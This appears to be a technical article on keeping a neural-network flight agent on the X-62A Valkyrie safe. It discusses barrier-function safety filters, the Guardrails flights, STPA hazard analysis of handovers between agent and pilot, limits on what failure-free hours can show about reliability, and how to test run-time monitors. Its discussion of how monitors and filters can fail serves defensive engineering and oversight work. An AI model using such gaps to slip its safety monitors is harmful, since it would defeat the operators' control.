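The filter does nothing for about 11 seconds, then raises the load factor until the aircraft levels out just above the floor. With c = 0.1, it would intervene after about six seconds, at a height of 505 metres, and correct the descent more gradually. A higher c delays the correction but requires a sharper one.

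The calculation fails at steeper banks, where 4 g no longer provides the assumed upward acceleration. Changing the load factor alone cannot solve this, so the filter also needs a condition on the roll rate. It could use a second barrier function, the difference between 60 degrees and the current bank angle. With a constant of 1 per second, an agent in a 40-degree bank could roll further at no more than 20 degrees a second, or 5 degrees a second in a 55-degree bank. The aircraft could then never exceed 60 degrees, which would seriously restrict it in a dogfight. A less restrictive filter would calculate the height lost while rolling back towards level, as Auto GCAS does by predicting the whole recovery.

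### The Guardrails flights on the X-62A

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, a team tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A, completing 14 test points in five flights. Singletary and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, Guardrails was the first control system based on barrier functions to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot provided the inputs and often tried to break the limits.

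Guardrails does not solve an optimisation problem. It predicts the path of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin along that path. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The blending factor λ is e^(−βm), where β is a constant and m is the margin, or zero if the margin is negative. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If the pilot commands 1 g, the backup commands 2 g and λ is 0.5, the blended command is 1.5 g. Blending takes less computation than the optimisation, but the result may not be the safe command closest to the pilot's. For load-factor limits, Guardrails clips the command.

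The paper describes six tests in detail, and the last row of this table combines two of them.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within limits, but the measured load factor overshot by fractions of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed within the limits |
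| Geofence, a boundary around restricted airspace | Flew straight at the boundary, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once, with the nose about five degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees, with load-factor commands of 1 to 3 g, and broke neither limit |
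| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Pushed against the limits repeatedly, for ten minutes in one test | The aircraft respected the floor and geofence, but the load factor overshot slightly |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate but describe the load-factor overshoots as minor violations. They attribute these to the difference between the real aircraft's response and the simple delay in their model. A slightly lower limit on the command would leave room for the overshoot. The altitude and geofence results are more convincing, but the paper shows how close the aircraft came to each limit only on graphs, without stating the distances.

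In one of the tests with all three kinds of limit, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to avoid the geofence. Level flight at that bank requires 3.9 g, so the aircraft had almost no margin under the 4 g limit to stop a descent, and the limits came close to conflicting. Some tests also caused rapid losses of speed, which Guardrails did not control. The team suggests preventing these losses by adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

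When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The guardrails also started to act relatively far from the floor. A stronger response near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the team preferred to leave the pilot some control.

Guardrails computed load factor and roll rate, two of the three commands that the Valkyrie's agent used. The same kind of filter could therefore sit between such an agent and the host flight computer, with throttle left to the agent or to a separate controller. But the flights did not test the filter with a learned agent. Although a pilot who tries to break the limits tests the filter hard, a network may produce command patterns that no pilot would, such as sharp reversals several times a second.

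Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew learned controllers under a filter on a much smaller scale in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, using quadrotors in a caged laboratory to imitate one spacecraft inspecting another. They trained the neural networks with PPO and no filter, then flew them without further training. The filter enforced six conditions at once, including a version of the stopping-distance formula. They report that the networks and filter coped with real disturbances. However, the simulated spacecraft could accelerate at only 0.078 m/s², so the filter had far more time to act than it would on a jet.

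### Wrong models and wrong measurements

The barrier function's guarantee depends on a, the upward acceleration the aircraft can achieve. If that is only 7 m/s² instead of 9.81, stopping a 60 m/s descent takes 257 metres instead of 183. A filter using the higher figure could start the recovery 74 metres too low. An error in the altitude reading would add to this, as it does for a fixed trip.

Engineers can allow for such errors by adding a buffer or by requiring the filter to work across a range of accelerations and wind conditions. Either method makes the filter act earlier. Singletary and colleagues defend their simplified model of the X-62A by citing robots that stayed safe with even simpler models. Their altitude and geofence tests support using the simplified model for one well-understood aircraft, but the load-factor overshoots show that small errors occur in flight.

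A buffer does not help much if a sensor fails completely. A recovery system with a faulty attitude measurement could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS checks the systems it depends on and does not start a recovery if one has failed. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking that components are still sending messages and that their readings are plausible. On an uncrewed aircraft, another safeguard has to take over when the monitor switches itself off.

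### Limits that conflict

Sometimes no command can satisfy every limit. An aircraft flying low towards restricted airspace may need its lift both to turn away and to stay above the ground. One design gives each limit its own monitor and deals with the most urgent danger first. The aircraft might then avoid the ground but cross the boundary, which is probably the right choice if the airspace is empty. Another design handles both limits together and may find a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

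An active filter can rank the limits mathematically. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, add a "slack variable" δ to each condition that the spacecraft may break in an emergency. The filter then minimises

‖u − u_agent‖² + Σ pᵢ δᵢ²

Here u stands for all the commands together, and each δᵢ measures how far the filter relaxes condition i. The penalties pᵢ are very large, for example 10¹², so the filter relaxes a condition only when no command satisfies them all. At least one condition must have no slack. For an aircraft, engineers might make the ground an absolute limit and let the filter relax the boundary of the test range. They would have to rank the conditions before the flight, since the filter has only a fraction of a second to act.

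### Tactical performance and dependence on the filter

A filter that acts too early can make an agent lose a fight. An opponent might escape by diving towards the floor if the filter forces the agent to level out first. Auto GCAS reduces this problem by waiting until late in a dive to intervene, and pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers for flying low. The test team could likewise choose an agent's buffers before each sortie.

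*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a safety filter in place can, with enough training, perform as well as the best agent that obeys the safety limits. If those limits rule out the winning manoeuvre, the filtered agent still cannot use it.

Another drawback of training with a filter is that the agent may never learn to stop a dive itself if the filter always does so in time. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training this way "always runs the risk of forming dependence". *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues in response that this is not a problem if the filter also runs when the agent is in use, and that training methods can reduce dependence.

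If a sensor failure shut the filter down, an agent that depended on it would be flying without having learned to avoid unsafe commands itself. An agent trained entirely without a filter may instead keep pushing against the limits and make the aircraft oscillate. A sensible compromise would be to train with the filter, penalise the agent whenever the filter corrects it, and then test the agent in simulation with the filter switched off.

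### Safe flying and the mission

A filter can enforce only the limits that engineers can define using available measurements. It can keep an agent above an altitude floor, inside the test range and, if it receives the chase aircraft's position, a safe distance from that aircraft. Within those limits, the agent could still pursue the wrong opponent or ignore an order to turn back. Engineers can convert some mission rules into limits, such as a ban on flying over a town, but altitude and bank angle do not show whether another aircraft is hostile. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

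## Handing control between agent and pilot, and the hazard analysis behind it

When a safeguard switched off the agent on the Valkyrie, a scripted manoeuvre took over first, followed by the remote pilot, whose only information came from his displays and colleagues. The test team examined these handovers with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts use it to find commands that could lead to an accident, even when every part works as designed.

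### How STPA works

Traditional hazard analysis usually divides a system into parts, estimates how likely each is to fail and combines the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on STPA, argue that this method misses accidents in which nothing fails. One of their examples is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

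Neural networks fit the traditional method badly because it relies on failure rates. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out from records of similar pumps, but a network with fixed weights does not wear out. If it gives an unsafe command, the likely cause is a poor response to a particular situation, and there is no table of failure rates for that.

STPA has four steps. Bowers and Thomas illustrate the method with an imagined problem on the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet that could land on aircraft carriers:

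1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss might be a destroyed aircraft, and a hazard might be an aircraft in the air with too little fuel to land safely.
2. The team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what can give each command and what information comes back. Here a remote operator supervises an autonomous controller, which flies the aircraft.
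3. For each command, the team looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be dangerous because it is missing, because it comes in the wrong situation, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. The X-47B's controller might abort a landing when there is too little fuel for another attempt.
4. The team looks for causal scenarios, which explain why somebody or something would give that command.

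In the X-47B example, the controller estimates the crosswind at the landing site from the aircraft's sideways slip at a higher altitude, where the wind is stronger, because it has no direct measurement. If the estimate is too high, it aborts the landing at once. The remote operator could order the aircraft to land anyway, but he has a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable, so he expects a landing and sends no order. Both decisions are reasonable given the information available, but the aircraft runs out of fuel.

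The losses need not be accidents. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner analyzed a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320 and listed the loss of test data alongside injury and damage. They also think that starting from the losses makes it harder to use the analysis merely to justify a plan the team has already written.

### Three sessions before the first flight

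The Valkyrie analysis took place in three sessions. The first lasted four days and covered only the aircraft. The second lasted five days and added the agent. The third lasted two days and covered the agent in more detail. The first two sessions included training, so the analysis itself took fewer than eleven days.

According to the abstract from MIT AeroAstro, the team applied STPA after the usual airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests, and still found new risks and undocumented assumptions. The abstract lists gaps in the command limiters and safety trips, confusion over who was in control, and new risks from the transition manoeuvre.

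This is good evidence that the earlier reviews were incomplete, but weaker evidence that STPA was the best way to complete them. A team that spent several days on a second review would probably have found something with any method, and nobody has reported a comparison group at Eglin that spent the same time on a traditional analysis.

Bowers and Thomas concentrated on how people would run the tests, not on the internal design of the aircraft or the network. The team did not have to predict the network's behaviour because they treated the agent as a black box that could do anything, but their analysis therefore could not distinguish a bad command the agent would give every few minutes from one it would never give.

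### Who could command what

The control structure for the tests included four people, the agent, and the host flight computer. The table lists what each could do and what information each received.

| Person or system | Commands | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| Test conductor | Tells the team to start a test point, abort, begin a recovery or avoid weather and other aircraft | Acknowledgements and reports by voice |
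| Remote pilot | Turns autonomy mode on or off, flies the aircraft, begins a recovery | Aircraft status, whether autonomy mode is on, the reason for any automatic disable |
| Autonomy operator | Loads the agent's task, disables the agent | Status of the agent and aircraft, the agent's commands, whether the agent is in control |
| Chase pilot | None to the aircraft; warns the others of weather and nearby aircraft | What he can see and hear |
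| Agent | Requests control, commands roll rate, load factor and throttle, disables itself | Aircraft state, limits, consent to take control |
| Host flight computer | Moves the control surfaces, sets the throttle, limits or disables the agent, runs the transition manoeuvre | Airspeed, altitude, load factor and attitude |

Bowers and Thomas do not explain whether "recovery" meant a return to safe flight or the parachute descent that ends a sortie. The difference would matter in an emergency, so a briefing would have to specify which was meant.

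The display that showed whether the agent was in control was almost certainly the autonomy operator's. The remote pilot had to take over if the agent was not in control, but his own display did not show this.

### Switching off the agent by hand

The remote pilot and the autonomy operator could each disable the agent at any time, and the test conductor could order an abort by voice. The team also set abort limits in advance. If the aircraft exceeded one, someone had to switch off the agent, even if its flying otherwise looked reasonable.

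People can enforce limits that the aircraft's automatic trips do not cover, such as the distance to the chase aircraft, but they react more slowly. In the earlier example of a 20-degree dive at 200 m/s, an automatic trip had to act 376 metres above the altitude floor. If a person takes five seconds to notice the problem and press the switch, the aircraft loses another 342 metres, so the abort limit would have to be about 720 metres above the floor. A warning from the chase pilot could take longer still, because he has to see the problem and describe it before the remote pilot can react.

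Manual disable also needs a working radio link to the aircraft. If the link fails, only the automatic limits can protect the aircraft. Bowers and Thomas do not list a lost-link response among their seven safeguards, although an uncrewed jet of this size almost certainly has one.

Before the flights, the team also held briefings on unsafe behaviour the agent might show. Such briefings can shorten reaction times. For example, a pilot who has heard that the agent might start a growing oscillation may recognise it on the second swing instead of the fourth. But briefings can only cover behaviours that someone has thought of, which is one reason to do a hazard analysis first.

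### What "autonomy mode" did not tell the pilot

The remote pilot's display showed whether autonomy mode was on. During the analysis, the team found that having the mode on "did not always mean the agent was in control", and that the pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The abstract calls the resulting scenarios "potentially catastrophic".

The control structure suggests that autonomy mode could be on while the agent was not flying. The pilot turned on the mode to allow the agent to take over, but the agent then had to request control and the host flight computer had to consent. The display may also have continued to show the mode as on after the agent disabled itself, but Bowers and Thomas do not say whether this could happen.

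STPA can trace such a problem back from a command that the pilot fails to give. The display problem in this example is documented, and the rest is an illustration:

- **Unsafe control action:** the remote pilot does not steer the aircraft when the agent is not flying it and the edge of the test range is close.
- **The pilot's belief:** the agent is in control and will turn in time.
- **The information behind it:** the display shows that autonomy mode is on. The aircraft is flying straight and level, which fits what the pilot expects of the agent.
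- **The pilot's decision:** he leaves the controls alone, because touching them would spoil the test point.
- **The cause in the design:** one indicator has to stand for both permission to take control and actual control.

The pilot's display does not show the fact he needs, so telling him to pay more attention would not solve this problem. The autonomy operator could tell him by radio, but only if the operator notices the change and nobody else is talking. A separate indicator for the agent would be more reliable, and Bowers and Thomas recommend one that is "unambiguous".

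A pilot might also make the opposite mistake of thinking that the agent is off, and start to fly while it is still sending commands. The Valkyrie had a conventional autopilot as well, so even a pilot who knew that the agent was off could be unsure whether he or the autopilot had control.

McCafferty and Bumgardner found almost the same flaw on their scale model. An indicator showed that the guidance computer was healthy and should be able to take control, but not whether it had done so. If the computer failed and control returned to the operator, he might not know that he had to fly. The team added a tone to signal that change and asked a second person to watch the control mode. The operator also had to assume, each time he switched over, that the computer would not take control, a simple precaution that kept him ready to fly. The two discoveries are not fully independent, since McCafferty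 and Bumgardner cite the Valkyrie paper and may have been looking for the problem.

It is unclear whether the Valkyrie's pilot had a better display by 25 July. The abstract says the team created new mitigations for the command limiters, but it describes those for the confusion over control only as "proposed". The 2024 slides still present the indicator as a recommendation, so the team may have flown with a procedure instead.

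### The transition manoeuvre

The Valkyrie's transition manoeuvre was meant to keep a remote pilot from suddenly receiving an aircraft in a steep bank, with little time to work out what it was doing. The manoeuvre brought roll and pitch to zero, steadied the aircraft at its current speed and then gave the pilot control. Because the handover came last, the pilot probably could not steer when the agent was disabled.

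According to the abstract, the manoeuvre "introduced new unforeseen risks", but it does not name them, and the findings in the slides do not cover the manoeuvre. The scenarios that follow are therefore illustrations, not reported problems.

If an envelope trip disables the agent because the aircraft is too slow, levelling the wings helps by lowering the stall speed. But if the manoeuvre then holds the current speed, the aircraft remains too slow until the pilot takes over and accelerates.

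Zero pitch may not produce level flight either. A wing usually has to meet the air at a small upward angle to produce enough lift, and the required angle increases as the aircraft slows. If the aircraft needs 5 degrees and the manoeuvre holds its nose on the horizon, it descends at 5 degrees. At 100 m/s, it would lose almost 9 metres every second, and after a trip at the altitude floor it would keep sinking.

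The manoeuvre could also endanger the chase aircraft. In July, Major Elder flew his F-15E within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of the Valkyrie. Imagine the two side by side in a 2 g turn at 200 m/s, with the F-15E on the outside. If the Valkyrie levels its wings and the F-15E continues to turn, the distance between their paths shrinks by

d = ½ g √(n_z² − 1) t²

At a load factor of 2, the sideways acceleration is 17 m/s², so the F-15E would cross the Valkyrie's path after about six seconds, ignoring the time the Valkyrie takes to roll level. The chase pilot can avoid this by staying on the inside of turns or keeping further away, but must know that the Valkyrie flies straight when its agent is disabled.

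Levelling the aircraft whenever an agent is switched off suits only some situations. The host flight computer recorded why it had disabled the agent, so designers could have used that reason to choose a response, such as a gentle climb if the agent had flown too low. This would have needed more testing than a single scripted response and given the pilot more behaviours to remember.

McCafferty and Bumgardner describe two other handover hazards, both from the scale model. Somebody could accidentally move the throttle in the control station while the guidance computer was flying, which would change the engines' power as soon as the operator took over. Somebody could also switch off the autopilot by accident while two operators were changing seats. The team banned seat changes during flight and had the operator note the throttle position before each handover.

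### A neural-network wingman in formation flight

In a 2022 analysis, Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a proposed test named Have Leash, in which a neural network would steer an X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. Run-time assurance would guard against collisions and geofence breaches, a separate monitor would enforce the aircraft's own limits, and a safety pilot on board would serve as backup.

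The analysis covered only the time from when an engineer turned the network on to when he turned it off, with two aircraft flying in daylight and good weather, without opponents. Hobbs and colleagues defined five types of accident and six hazards, and listed 14 conditions that could contribute to these hazards, including a lost GPS signal and an overloaded pilot.

Their appendix contains about 69 different unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements. Of these, 42 unsafe actions and 42 requirements concern what the lead aircraft sends to the wingman. Most of these repeat the same two problems, a wrong value or a missing one, for each measurement, such as speed or fuel level. Only four unsafe actions concern the network's output. The totals therefore depend heavily on how finely the team divided the signals and are a poor guide to where the danger was greatest. McCafferty and Bumgardner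 reached a similar total, 73, for an aircraft without a neural network.

The individual requirements are more useful than the totals. Among them are:

- The switch that chooses between the network and the pilot must default to the pilot if it has a fault or receives no signal.
- The run-time assurance system must send commands in the units that the switch expects, since it might otherwise send feet per second to software that expects knots.
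- The controls must warn the crew before anyone turns run-time assurance back on when the aircraft is already too close to the lead or outside the geofence.
- The monitor must correctly report whether it has given control to the pilot, because a wrong report could leave him unaware that he has to fly.

The last requirement addresses the confusion found on the Valkyrie. Hobbs and colleagues also had the switch itself send its position to the pilot and engineer, which would have given the Valkyrie's pilot the missing information. They used STPA to identify the need for several such signals while they could still change the design.

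Some of their solutions would protect the Valkyrie less well. Several requirements depend on a safety pilot on board comparing his instruments with the view outside, which a remote pilot cannot do. Returning control to a remote pilot after a fault also helps only if the radio link works and he is ready.

Many of the other requirements require the crew to follow a "contingency plan" without specifying what it should contain. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that writing these plans would be a substantial task of its own.

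### "Effective but imperfect"

Bowers and Thomas call the Valkyrie's safety framework "effective but imperfect" and warn that the aircraft's own mechanisms "would not prevent all likely concerns". Their assessment is more cautious than Colonel Hamilton's statement in the Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement that the July flight had "proved out" the framework. It is also the better guide to the framework's quality, because they had looked for its gaps.

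Their complaint that a fixed design forced the team to cover gaps with procedures matches the experience of McCafferty and Bumgardner, whose remedies were mostly procedural, although they could still influence the instruments and displays. A procedure is quick to introduce, but people have to remember it on every flight, often when they are busiest. If a display shows who is in control, nobody has to remember to ask.

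STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that this stopped people from dismissing a mistake because an operator "would never do that" and made them consider when an operator might. But a test director also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and STPA does not distinguish a danger expected once in ten flights from one expected once in ten million. STPA also does not show whether the network can do its job, so the team needs simulations and flight tests to find out.

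Leveson and Thomas claim that in comparative studies STPA found every cause that older methods identified, plus many others, at much lower cost. McCafferty and Bumgardner agree that it probably finds more risks but report that it took significantly longer than a traditional test hazard analysis. They may be comparing STPA with different kinds of analysis, since a traditional analysis of a whole aircraft takes far more work than a hazard worksheet for a test. The experience with the scale model is more relevant to a flight-test team. Bowers and Thomas themselves recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis.

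The results also depend on who takes part. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report on a trial in which specialists from aviation authorities and NASA used STPA to find flaws in real aircraft systems that professional teams had overlooked. They warn, however, that success is limited without training, practice and an experienced facilitator. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook and the Valkyrie analysis, so the evaluation is not an independent endorsement, and its conclusions come largely from surveys of the participants.

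For the Valkyrie, the right group had to include people who knew the aircraft and people who knew the agent, since separate programmes had developed them. Bowers and Thomas advise inviting testers, operators and system experts, preferably in person. In the scale-model project, for example, the team insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps. When they checked the documentation together, the engineer who had programmed the controller explained that the code contained such a command, but that it had been disabled. Without him, they might have had to inspect the software or test the controls to find out.

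## What two successful flights say about reliability

The Air Force called both Valkyrie flights successful. That could mean that the agent can fly the aircraft, that the safety layers work, or that the agent is reliable. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Public evidence from the two flights |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can fly the aircraft | One flight with the agent in control for a known time, with recordings of what it did | Official statements that it flew, but no recordings |
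| The safety layers work | Trips and faults that the team provoked on purpose, with the aircraft's response to each | A statement that the July flight demonstrated "safety guardrails", but no number of trips |
| The agent is reliable | Many hours without failure, flown by one fixed version in realistic conditions | At most three hours in July, an unknown time in August and no failure count |

One good flight shows that an agent can fly an aircraft. Measuring how often the agent fails, which is what reliability concerns, requires counting its failures and flight hours.

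"Failure" also needs a definition. If the agent descends below its altitude floor and a trip disables it, the agent has failed even though the safety layers have worked. The aircraft returns undamaged, and the Air Force can truthfully call the flight a success.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose an agent fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it flies for T hours without failing is

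e^(−λT)

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a failure-free test, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

At any higher failure rate, the test would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time, so a failure-free result rules out those rates with 95% confidence. Three hours without a failure therefore rule out only rates above about one failure an hour. The agent may be far more reliable than that, but three hours are too few to show it (see the next table).

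| True failure rate | Chance of three hours without a failure |
|---|---|
| One an hour | 5% |
| One in 10 hours | 74% |
| One in 100 hours | 97% |
| One in 100,000 hours | 99.997% |

An agent that fails once every 100 hours on average is almost as likely to complete a three-hour flight without failure as one that fails once every 100,000 hours. To show that an agent fails no more than once every 100,000 hours, testers would need about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 34 years of continuous flying or 100,000 sorties as long as the one in July. If the agent failed once during those tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 3/T to about 4.7/T, where T is the number of hours flown, and testers would need about 474,000 hours.

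The Valkyrie's agent almost certainly flew for only part of the three hours, so the bound of one failure an hour is too low. If the agent was in control for one hour, the bound is three failures an hour. Including the August flight would not change the result much. If it added three clean hours, the bound would fall from one failure an hour to one in two hours. These bounds also assume that there were no failures, and the Air Force has not published a count for either flight.

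The formula depends on three assumptions:

- **The failure rate is constant.** An agent may fly level for hours without trouble and fail mostly in hard turns. If it spent ten minutes of a clean flight turning hard, those ten minutes exclude only rates above 18 failures per hour of hard turning.
- **The test conditions are representative.** Clean hours over an empty range in good weather say little about a crowded sky or a storm.
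- **The software does not change.** The hours have to belong to the version that will fly next.

### Accident rates for a fighter and a large drone

The American military's most serious accidents are Class A mishaps, which cost at least $2.5 million, destroy an aircraft, or cause a death or permanent total disability. Over its service life, the F-16 has had between three and four Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, according to the Air Force Safety Center. An agent would need about 86,000 failure-free hours to show a rate as low as 3.5 per 100,000. The upper bound from three failure-free hours is almost 30,000 times higher than that rate.

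The MQ-9 Reaper, a large propeller-driven drone, averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps and nearly 4.6 destroyed aircraft a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). Roughly assuming the fleet flew about 300,000 hours a year, that is 2.4 mishaps and 1.5 losses per 100,000 hours. The drone's rate would be of the same order of magnitude as the fighter's.

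These rates include accidents from every cause, while the calculation for the agent covers only the agent. The propeller in the magazine's headline came off because of a problem with a ring that has a history of wearing out, and no controller could have prevented that. But if a trip disables an agent twice an hour, this adds nothing to the mishap rate as long as the aircraft survives. A fair comparison would be between losses of aircraft flown by agents, with all their safeguards running, and losses of similar aircraft flown by people.

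Accident rates also change over time. The Associated Press' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reports that the rate of severe accidents across the American military was 55% higher in the 2024 budget year than four years earlier. Detecting a change of that size takes a very large number of flight hours, more than any test programme for a single drone could provide.

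### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, gave the classic statement of this problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out, but they argue that it can still have a failure rate because inputs from the outside world vary at random and trigger its faults at random times. The same reasoning applies to a neural network with fixed weights.

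A common requirement for life-critical systems is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy continuously would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement. Because each remaining fault is rarer than the last, testers running ten inputs a second would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to appear.

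The Valkyrie is a much easier case than an airliner. Butler and Finelli's strongest conclusion applies only to rates below one failure in 10 million hours. They consider two alternatives, accepting a less demanding requirement or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and find neither appealing. A less demanding requirement is reasonable for a drone that flies over water and that the Air Force built to be risked. A thousand such aircraft flying 300 hours each would collect 300,000 hours in a year. The Air Force could then measure a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, but only after it had bought and fielded the aircraft.

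Other researchers set different limits on reliability claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worries that engineers may miss chances to reduce risk if standards omit such numbers. The three papers are compatible. Modest claims are possible, and one may be enough for an uncrewed aircraft over an empty range.

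### After the software changes

Retraining changes the network's weights, which in effect produces a different controller. The new version may fly better on average and still fail in a situation that the old one handled. Suppose a team flies 30 clean three-hour sorties and retrains the agent after each one. Pooling all 90 hours suggests a failure rate below one in 30 hours, but the version that will fly next has no flight hours and the one before it has only three.

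Butler and Finelli make the same point about repaired programs. Testers can measure the final version's reliability by testing it without further changes, but if they estimate its reliability from the record of earlier versions, they are extrapolating.

Retraining an agent does not change the airframe, the radio link, the command limiters or the crew's procedures, so earlier flight hours that tested them still count as evidence. If any of ACE's many software changes on the X-62A affected the safeguards, the earlier evidence about those safeguards weakened too.

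A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, studied this problem for the Air Force. In its 2023 chapter on methods, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (DAF is the Department of the Air Force), the committee agrees with the Pentagon's operational test office that any substantive update to a safety-critical system needs an operational test before the update enters service. The committee expects larger changes to need more testing, and later versions to need less than early ones.

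That works for ordinary software, where an engineer can often see which functions an edit affects. It is harder for a neural network, because a small change in many weights can alter its output in situations nobody meant to affect. Engineers can partly address this by running the old and new versions through the same large set of simulated situations and examining those where their commands differ.

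### When simulated hours count

Simulation could supply the missing hours quickly. The 2,100 simulator copies in the earlier example would log 300,000 hours in about seven hours. Butler and Finelli doubted that faster testing would help with flight control, partly because checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. That objection is much weaker for a limit such as an altitude floor, which a computer can check at once. It is still an open question whether the simulated hours are true to life.

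The agent's failures fall into those that the simulator can reproduce and those that come from something the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. The total rate is the sum:

λ_total = λ_simulated + λ_gap

Three million failure-free hours in the simulator limit the first term to one failure per million hours. Only real flying can limit the second term, λ_gap. Three failure-free hours in the air limit it to one failure per hour, so the limit on the total is also one per hour, and another billion simulated hours would not lower it.

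Engineers validate a simulator to argue that λ_gap is small. They fly a manoeuvre, run the same commands through the simulator and check that the two results agree within a tolerance they set beforehand. Suppose the simulator predicts the height lost in a pull-up to within ten metres, for speeds of 150 to 200 m/s and load factors up to 2. Simulated hours inside that range are then fair evidence about the altitude floor, but hours at 120 m/s and 3 g are not, nor are hours in which the agent depends on a radar model that nobody has compared with a real radar.

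The National Academies accept simulation on similar terms. Their chapter proposes testing updates under realistic conditions in a "digital twin", a simulation that engineers keep matched to a particular real system. The twin would be formally validated and officially accredited as good enough for a stated purpose. But the committee described the Air Force's simulations and digital twins at the time as ad hoc. The Air Force has published no comparison between simulated and real Valkyrie flights, so outsiders cannot count any of the simulated hours as evidence of reliability.

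### Testing the monitors themselves

A flight in which no trip acts looks the same whether the agent stayed within limits throughout or the trip was broken. Such a flight does show that the trip rarely acts without cause, which is useful, but it doesn't test whether the trip acts when the agent crosses a limit.

For a monitor the right unit is the occasion on which it has to act. If it fails with probability q each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. For large n, the 95% bound is

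q ≈ 3 / n

Without any trials, the filter's failure rate, q, could be anything. After 300 successes, q is at most about 1%. If the 14 test points in the Guardrails flights on the X-62A each count as one independent success, they show only that q is less than about 19%.

Testers therefore have to trigger the monitors. The next table gives some ways to do this on an aircraft like the Valkyrie. These are illustrations, since nobody has published the tests at Eglin.

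| Safeguard | How to provoke it | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude trip | Set the floor thousands of metres too high and descend through it | The aircraft disables the agent and levels out with little loss of height |
| Command limiter | Replace the agent with a script that asks for too much load factor | The aircraft never exceeds the maximum |
| Agent's self-disable | Raise the floor only in the autonomy software | The host flight computer receives the signal and takes over |
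| Response to a frozen agent | Stop the autonomy software, on the ground first | The host flight computer notices within a fraction of a second |
| Backup for a bad measurement | Feed one altitude channel a false value on the ground | A check that uses another source still acts |

A scripted "bad agent" is especially useful because it breaks limits on demand, which a trained agent may not do. It could also command the 60-degree bank at 1 g that worried Bowers and Thomas, high enough to leave the aircraft plenty of room to recover.

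*Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a recent test of this kind on a missile safety system. The system uses satellite positioning and fixed rules to decide by itself when to end the flight of a missile that has left its corridor. On 13 September 2025 the team flew it on a crewed NASA aircraft and had the pilots cross virtual boundaries on purpose. On a missile the resulting command would end the flight, but in this test the team only had to check that the system detected the crossing and sent the command. The system also sent the command when the team simulated a loss of GPS, and it disabled itself after passing a set "gate", as its rules required.

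Agte and colleagues report that it passed every test, at less than half the cost of similar tests by traditional methods. They do not give the number of crossings, so their result yields no figure for q. The system is rule-based, with no learned parts, but the method also suits the envelope trips around a neural network, which are rule-based too. If a trip fails on a Valkyrie flown by an agent, the aircraft might be lost, whereas on a crewed aircraft the team loses one test point.

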